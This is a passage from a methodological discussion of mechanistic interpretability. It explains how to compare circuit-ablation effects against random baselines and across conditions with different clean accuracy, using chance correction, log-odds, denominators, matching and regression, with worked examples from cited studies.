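Even in a fair comparison, having a larger effect than random components shows only that the chosen ones matter more than most. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. If a feature lowers the probability of a sentence because the sentence breaks a rule, ablating the feature should make ungrammatical sentences more likely without changing the probability of grammatical ones.

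The study tested six models on 13 grammatical phenomena. The models were fairly competent, preferring the grammatical sentence in 74% to 80% of pairs. In 59 of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon, ablating the chosen features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences significantly more than ablating random features did. Only one combination also met the other two criteria: the log-probability of grammatical sentences should barely change, and that of ungrammatical sentences should change more.

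In a test of subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, ablating the chosen features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 and of grammatical ones by 0.229. Ablating random features lowered both by about 0.02. The chosen features had a much larger effect than the random ones, but they affected both kinds of sentence almost equally.

Many different circuits can also pass the same comparison. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. They searched separately with groups of rare and common tokens, three times for each group. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with only one group also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

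A circuit that reproduces the behaviour this well should easily outperform random sets of connections. All 75 could do so without showing which differences between them reflect different mechanisms. The random sets also need the same scoring rule as the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from a circuit's components, rather than only the selected ones, could raise its apparent accuracy by 85 percentage points.

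### Stricter tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use an adjustable random baseline. In their sufficiency test, a circuit must be more faithful to the full model than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it must beat at least 96 of them. They then make the random circuits larger, and GPT-2 small's circuits for the two-name task and for choosing a later year both beat random circuits that contain 90% of the model's connections.

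They also apply three tests that don't rely on beating random circuits of the same size:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the examples.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter, judged against the removal of connections from paths added at random.

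| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into models by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Copying a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing program documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two-name task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that beat even very large random circuits failed all three of these tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the two-name circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

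A circuit passes these tests unless the data show a violation, so noisy data make passing easier. If the full model and the circuit are both guessing, each will outperform the other about half the time, and the circuit can pass the equivalence test without explaining anything. The tests are much more informative when the model is competent and there are enough examples to detect a violation.

Li and Subramani replace the random set with a more demanding comparison, the circuit for another task. They found circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using two search methods. For each task, they calculated

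$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_{\text{own}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{other}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit and $\overline{\Delta}_{\text{other}}$ is the average drop on the same task from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| Parts of the circuit | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
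| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

For most tasks, ablating the circuit of heads and MLP layers did more damage than ablating a matched random set. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The circuits shared many components, which the models seem to depend on for many kinds of tasks. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, although few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

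A small gap can also be a floor effect. If ablating either circuit takes accuracy to zero, the gap is zero even if one ablation disrupts the task much more than the other. Ablating only the components that the two circuits don't share can help reveal such a difference. For addition, ablating the components not shared with the other task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so part of the addition circuit was fairly specific to addition.

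Clean accuracy limits the comparison with random sets too. Li and Subramani measure necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

Gemma 2 2B got 80% of additions and 64% of true-or-false logic questions right. If ablating the random set does no harm and ablating the circuit removes all competence, necessity can reach 1 for addition. For the logic questions it would be only (64 − 50)/64, or 0.22, because a model that always answers "true" would still get about 50% right. Dividing by competence instead of clean accuracy would give 1 for both tasks. The circuits for the logic questions did have low necessity, but part of the reason may be that the models had little competence to lose.

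Li and Subramani had the same problem when they followed OLMo-2-1B through training. Its accuracy was around chance for most of that time, and they found necessity hard to interpret.

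## Comparing effects between conditions with different clean accuracy

An ablation that lowers accuracy by 30 points in a strong model and by 10 in a weak one can matter more in the weak model. If the weak model was only 10 points above chance, the ablation removed all of its above-chance accuracy. The same problem arises when comparing training checkpoints, languages or difficulty levels, because clean accuracy usually differs between them too.

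### Two drops and four measures

Suppose each question has four options, so chance accuracy is 25%. An ablation lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% in condition A and from 35% to 25% in condition B.

| Measure | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | 30 points | 10 points | How many more questions does the model get wrong? |
| Share of clean accuracy lost | 33% | 29% | What share of its score does the model lose, lucky guesses included? |
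| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 46% | 100% | What share of its competence does the model lose? |
| Change in log-odds | −1.79 | −0.48 | By what factor do the odds of a right answer fall? |

The log-odds of an accuracy $a$ are $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. In A, the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 6, from 9 to 1.5. In B, they fall by a factor of 1.6, from 0.54 to 0.33.

Three of the measures make the effect look larger in A, but B had little room to fall on any of them. A model that falls from 35% to chance, as B did, loses 10 points, 29% of its accuracy and 0.48 in log-odds. A model that falls from 90% to chance loses 65 points, 72% of its accuracy and 3.30 in log-odds. The share of above-chance accuracy lost is the right measure for claims about which model relies more on the component for whatever ability it has, and the raw drop is the right measure for claims about how much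 worse the model becomes in use. Log-odds don't take guessing into account, so they suit open-ended questions better than multiple choice.

The 100% is poorly known, however. With 200 questions, the standard error of B's clean accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

so its margin over chance is 10 points with a standard error of 3.4. The ablated accuracy has a standard error of 3.1 points. If we treat these two errors as independent, Fieller's method for ratios gives a 95% interval of 20% to 180% for the share lost in B, against 35% to 57% in A. The data are therefore compatible with B losing a smaller share of its competence than A. To bring the standard error of B's ablated accuracy down to 1 point, a tenth of its margin, a researcher would need about 1,900 questions.

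Each of the four measures ranks drops by their size on a scale that rises with accuracy: accuracy itself, its logarithm, the logarithm of the amount above chance, or log-odds. A's drop covers the range from 90% to 60%, and B's covers the range from 35% to 25%. Because these ranges don't overlap, either drop can come out larger, depending on the scale. If one range contained the other, the wider drop would be larger on every such scale. Strong and weak models often have ranges that don't overlap, so researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

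*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) contains a real example. It reports the effect of ablating the same four attention heads, all in layer 0, at three points in one training run. The task was to retrieve information from earlier in the text:

| Training step | Clean accuracy | Ablated accuracy | Drop | Share of clean accuracy lost | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98.2% | 39.6% | 58.6 points | 60% | −4.42 |
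| 4,000 | 84.3% | 15.1% | 69.2 points | 82% | −3.41 |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 17.3% | 82.2 points | 83% | −6.86 |

Between steps 800 and 4,000, the heads become more important as measured by the raw drop in accuracy, but less important as measured by log-odds. The range between ablated and clean accuracy at step 10,000 contains the range at step 800, so the heads matter more at step 10,000 on every scale. The exact change in log-odds at step 10,000 is unreliable, because it would be 0.7 smaller if clean accuracy were 99.0% instead of 99.5%. Ablating random heads in layers 6 and 7 changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but this is a weak control for heads in layer 0, where ablation may cause more general damage.

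### Fixed and moving denominators

Researchers who divide by clean accuracy can use each condition's own value or one value for all conditions. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide an analogy from outside interpretability in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They had four language-model agents solve maths problems in sequence, each seeing only the previous agent's output. They inserted a wrong value at the first stage and measured retention, which is accuracy with the fault divided by accuracy without it.

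In one experiment, Bu and colleagues varied how many of the three later agents could also see the original problem. When none could, Qwen3-14B solved 25 of 120 problems despite the fault. In another experiment, all three received the problem with every word blanked out, and Qwen3-14B solved 23. Yet retention was 0.368 in the first experiment and 0.221 in the second, because the denominators differed. The 0.368 is relative to the 68 problems that the same set-up solved without the fault, so its denominator changes with the set-up. The 0.221 uses a fixed denominator, the 104 problems solved without the fault when all the later agents could read the problem. Both ratios had the same metric name until Bu and colleagues separated them. If both had used 104, retention would have been 0.240 and 0.221.

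A weak system can look robust when retention is measured relative to each model's own clean accuracy. When the later agents couldn't see the problem, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest retention of the four models, 0.667, but it solved only 24 problems without the fault and 16 with it, so it had few correct answers to lose. Phi-4 fell from 100 problems to 23, a retention of 0.230. The interval for Llama ran from 0.407 to 1.000, and Bu and colleagues conclude that the fault did not detectably reduce its performance.

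The retention ratio can also fall while accuracy with the fault improves. When two later agents could see the problem instead of one, Qwen3-14B's accuracy with the fault rose from about 53% to 60%. Its retention fell from 0.762 to 0.692 because accuracy without the fault rose more, from 70.0% to 86.7%.

A fixed denominator avoids this but can produce scores above 1. Llama originally solved 24 problems without the fault. When all of its later agents could see the problem, it solved 44 with the fault, which gives a score of 1.83. The same set-up solved 46 without the fault, so the fault hadn't helped.

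A denominator that changes between conditions is better for measuring what share of a model's current ability comes from a component, while a fixed one is better for measuring whether the component's absolute contribution has grown. In both cases, readers need the clean and ablated accuracies to see which part of the ratio has changed.

### Circuits in models that are still learning

The choice of denominator is especially important when comparing training checkpoints, because the same model starts out unable to do the task and becomes good at it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models throughout training, on four tasks that included the two-name task. At each checkpoint, they took the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance at that checkpoint, so the denominator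 changed during training. If the model's logit difference is 3.5, the circuit has to reach 2.8. If it is 0.1, the circuit has to reach only 0.08, which it might do by chance. If it is −0.75, a circuit with no preference between the answers does better than the model.

Tigges and colleagues write that circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful. Their test of whether the algorithm for the two-name task stays the same starts only once every expected type of head has appeared in the circuit. They left out Pythia-70m, the smallest model, because it never learns the task. Their conclusion that the algorithm is stable therefore applies to models that have already learned the task.

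They did not apply the same restriction when reporting correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size, which use averages over all checkpoints and include Pythia-70m. Only 12 of the 154 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 training steps, so early circuits probably have little effect on the averages. Pythia-70m is a bigger concern on the two-name task, because none of its circuits for that task can explain a success.

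Even after a model has learned a task, a change in one head's effect does not necessarily mean that the algorithm has changed. In Pythia-160m, Tigges and colleagues found a head that began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held up. Someone who ablated only that head, once while it was copying and again after it stopped, could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped copying names.

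A circuit can also look well defined before the model can do the task. Li and Subramani measured how consistently the same components appear in the circuits for different examples. In OLMo-2-1B, this consistency peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, although accuracy was around chance for most of training. Consistent components alone therefore don't show that a model has a mechanism for solving the task.

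### Checkpoints below chance

Pythia models do worse than chance on the two-name task for part of their training. Dahiya and Blondin found that accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 0.317 in the model with 160 million parameters, 0.293 in the one with 410 million and 0.363 in the one with 1 billion, before recovering to near 1. The low points came after 1,000 or 2,000 training steps, or roughly 2 to 4 billion tokens. The dip below chance recurred in nine other training runs of the smallest model.

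The share of above-chance accuracy lost is hard to interpret when a checkpoint scores below chance. In the 160-million-parameter model, the margin over chance is −18.3 points. An ablation that raises accuracy to 50% removes 100% of this margin, but the model has lost a bias towards the wrong name.

To see how the effect of one intervention changes during training, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 3 to 5. They took the new state either from a prompt with a different name there or from random numbers scaled to the same size:

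| Checkpoint | Clean logit difference | With the state from another prompt | With a random state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.167 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −0.336 |

The same intervention raises the logit difference by about 0.95 early in training and lowers it by about 4.1 at the end. In all four cases, the model ends up close to indifferent between the names. The effect changes sign mostly because the clean logit difference is negative early in training and positive at the end. A random state works as well as a real one, so the effect comes from removing the original information.

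General damage is an unlikely explanation, because random states at other positions had different effects. At the name that occurs only once, for example, they lowered the logit difference at both checkpoints, by 3.5 and 9.1. The early result is therefore fair evidence that information at the second mention contributes to the wrong preference. It is not evidence about how the model finds the right name, because the model mostly fails to find it at this stage.

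Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the cause of the error. They used separate prompts to select a set of heads and replaced the heads' outputs with averages, which improved the logit difference at the low point by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name. This is much better evidence of a copying mechanism than the improvement alone, since general damage would not shift the contribution towards a particular name.

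They also copied the parameters of one head from the end of training into the early model. This head lowers the logit of the repeated name in the fully trained model. The transplant closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap between the early and final logit differences, and raised accuracy to 69%, 89% and 81%. The denominator of these percentages is that gap, about 4.5 logits in the smallest model. It is large and positive even though the early model's logit difference is negative, so the percentages are stable.

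### A floor and a ceiling for each condition

Work on probes provides another analogy. A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations. Probe scores have the same weakness as raw drops, because the highest score that anyone could reach may differ between conditions. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each score between a floor and a ceiling:

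$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the quantity's variation that a predictor explains. The floor is the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input.

Garg tested this on small transformers that learned to combine the results of several studies, a task for which the probe's floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the type of data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the quantity, not because the model's representation had deteriorated. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the available range that the probe recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82.

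The model still coped less well with the new data. Its prediction error was within 3% of the best possible on the original data, but 2.1 to 2.6 times the best possible on the new data. The information was still in the activations, but the model used it less well in its answers. Garg notes that probe scores don't show whether a model uses the information a probe can read.

Unlike clean accuracy, which depends on the model, Garg's ceiling depends on the data. If every question in the earlier example is answerable, the equivalent ceiling is 100% in both conditions. Taking chance as the floor then gives the chance-corrected score, which falls from 87% to 47% in A and from 13% to zero in B. These falls of 40 and 13 points measure each model's loss as a share of the whole task, not as a share of what it could originally do.

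The scaling's limits also apply to ablations. An estimated ceiling is often too low, which inflates the score. Garg doesn't apply the scaling when the estimated floor is well below chance. Similarly, the share of competence a model loses isn't meaningful at Dahiya and Blondin's early checkpoints.

### Matching on clean performance

The simplest way to avoid rescaling is to compare conditions with similar clean accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B with fairly similar clean accuracy. A probe reads the right class from the activations, and wherever the model's answer differs from the probe's, the intervention pushes the activations towards the probe's answer. This lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at step 143,000. A difference of about 7 points in clean accuracy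 can't plausibly explain such different results.

It is less clear what does explain them. The intervention takes its target from the probe, so it may fail early in training because the probe points to the wrong class. Using an oracle target produced a large effect even at that stage, which supports this reading. The layer also differed between checkpoints. Matching on accuracy rules out accuracy differences as an explanation, but not probe errors or the change of layer.

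Most conditions don't match so well, but a researcher can match individual questions by their clean margin over the strongest rival. Suppose a strong and a weak model each answer 1,000 questions:

| Clean margin | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 700 |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Above 2 | 800 | 100 |

An ablation that lowers every margin by 1 turns 100 right answers wrong in each model. That is 10% of the strong model's right answers and 33% of the weak model's. Among questions with margins between 0 and 2, it turns half the answers wrong in both models, which correctly shows that the ablation affects both equally.

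These matched questions are among the hardest for the strong model and the easiest for the weak one, so the result may not hold for other questions. Logits may also not be comparable between the models if one is generally more confident.

Matching on a noisy margin also leads to regression to the mean. Suppose the average margin is 3 in the strong model and −1 in the weak one, and half the variance between questions comes from the wording of the prompt. If a researcher selects questions with a margin of 1 in both models and then rewords them, the average margin will move to about 2 in the strong model and 0 in the weak one. The researcher can therefore check how good the match is by measuring the margins again with a second wording.

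### Using questions that every model gets right

Another design keeps only the questions that the clean model answers correctly in every condition, so all conditions have the same questions and a clean accuracy of 100%. This is better than applying a separate threshold to each model, such as Mueller and colleagues' requirement of good performance, because separate thresholds can leave different cases for each model.

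The shared set can be small. With accuracies of 90% and 35%, it contains between 25% and 35% of the questions, or 50 to 70 out of 200. Each model added to the comparison makes the set smaller and usually easier.

Lucky guesses can also make an ablation look far more damaging to the weak model than to the strong one. If each model either retrieves an answer or guesses among four options, about 4% of the strong model's correct answers are lucky guesses, compared with 62% of the weak model's. If an ablation removes no knowledge and only makes the models guess again on the questions they had guessed, accuracy on the shared questions falls by about 3 points in the strong model and 46 in the weak one, assuming the two models' successes are independent. The stricter filter, which repeats each question with the options reordered, removes most of this bias.

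Some studies deliberately select questions that have different outcomes in the two conditions. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) takes questions that a model answers correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, and patches activations from the English run into the other one. A patch succeeds if the answer becomes correct. Accuracy on these questions starts at zero in the other language, so patching cannot lower it, and the study therefore subtracts the successes that control patches produce. This subtraction is necessary, but it doesn't remove the differences between the questions selected for each language. They may be a few unusual failures in a language the model knows well, but most of the test in one it barely knows. A lower success rate in one language could therefore be due to its questions.

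### Adjusting for clean performance

Instead of discarding questions, a researcher can include clean performance in a regression:

$$e_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + \gamma m_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the drop in the margin on question $i$, $c_i$ is 1 in condition A and 0 in condition B, $m_i$ is the clean margin and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta$ estimates how much larger the effect is in A than in B for questions with the same clean margin.

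Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, made this kind of adjustment when testing whether single-language models have more similar internal representations if their languages are related. Some models were better than others, which could also affect similarity. Across 36 pairs of languages, similarity correlated at −0.64 with the difference in syntax and −0.43 with the models' average prediction error. Adding syntax to a regression that already included prediction error explained another 19% of the variation (p = 0.004), so model quality doesn't account for the whole pattern. But the 36 pairs come from nine languages, and one poor model affects eight pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 36 independent pairs would provide.

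Zhou and colleagues also patched activations from an English model into a German one and counted how often the patch raised the log-probability of the English model's answer. This score gives every fact equal weight, however strongly the German model holds it. But like accuracy, it ignores the size of the change, and a useless patch could succeed about half the time.

Regression can't make up for a lack of overlap in clean margins between conditions. If the margins run from 2 to 6 in A and from −3 to 1 in B, no question in A has the same margin as a question in B, and $\beta$ depends entirely on the assumption of a linear relationship.

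Adjustment can also remove the effect under study. Suppose one head adds 2 logits to the margin on average in A and 1 in B, with some variation between questions, and everything else in the two models contributes the same fixed amount. Ablating the head lowers the margin by twice as much on average in A. But each drop equals the clean margin minus that fixed amount, so the regression gives $\beta = 0$. Clean performance differs because of the head, so holding it constant hides the head's larger role in A. The estimate is therefore worth reporting both with and without the adjustment.

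### Plotting effects against clean performance

With many models, tasks or checkpoints, a researcher can plot each effect against clean accuracy and look for conditions that depart from the general pattern. Different accounts of the component predict different patterns. If it carries a fixed share $s$ of each model's competence, the drop in accuracy is

$$\text{drop} = s\,(a - c)$$

where $a$ is clean accuracy and $c$ is chance. This is a straight line that starts from zero at chance. With $s = 0.5$ and four options, the drop is 32.5 points at 90% accuracy and 5 points at 35%. If the ablation instead lowers the log-odds by 1 on open-ended questions, the drop is 13 points at 90%, 23 at 50% and 6 at 10%, so the pattern is a hump.

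Comparing the raw drops in conditions A and B doesn't show whether the component's role differs between them or whether they are just at different positions on the same curve. If eight other models lay close to the line for $s = 0.5$, A's drop of 30 points would be ordinary. B's drop of 10 points would be twice the expected 5, but with a standard error of a few points, it wouldn't be convincing evidence that B is an exception.

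The plot needs enough conditions to establish a curve, and neighbouring checkpoints of one model don't count as independent conditions. Checkpoints with near-chance accuracy, like most of those in Li and Subramani's study of OLMo-2-1B, also help little in estimating the slope.

In a plot of the accuracy drop against clean accuracy, clean accuracy affects both axes because it is also part of the drop. If chance variation makes a model's clean accuracy 3 percentage points too high, its marker moves right and up by that amount, which can create an upward slope where there is none. To avoid this, a researcher can estimate clean accuracy for the horizontal axis from one half of the questions and the drop from the other half.
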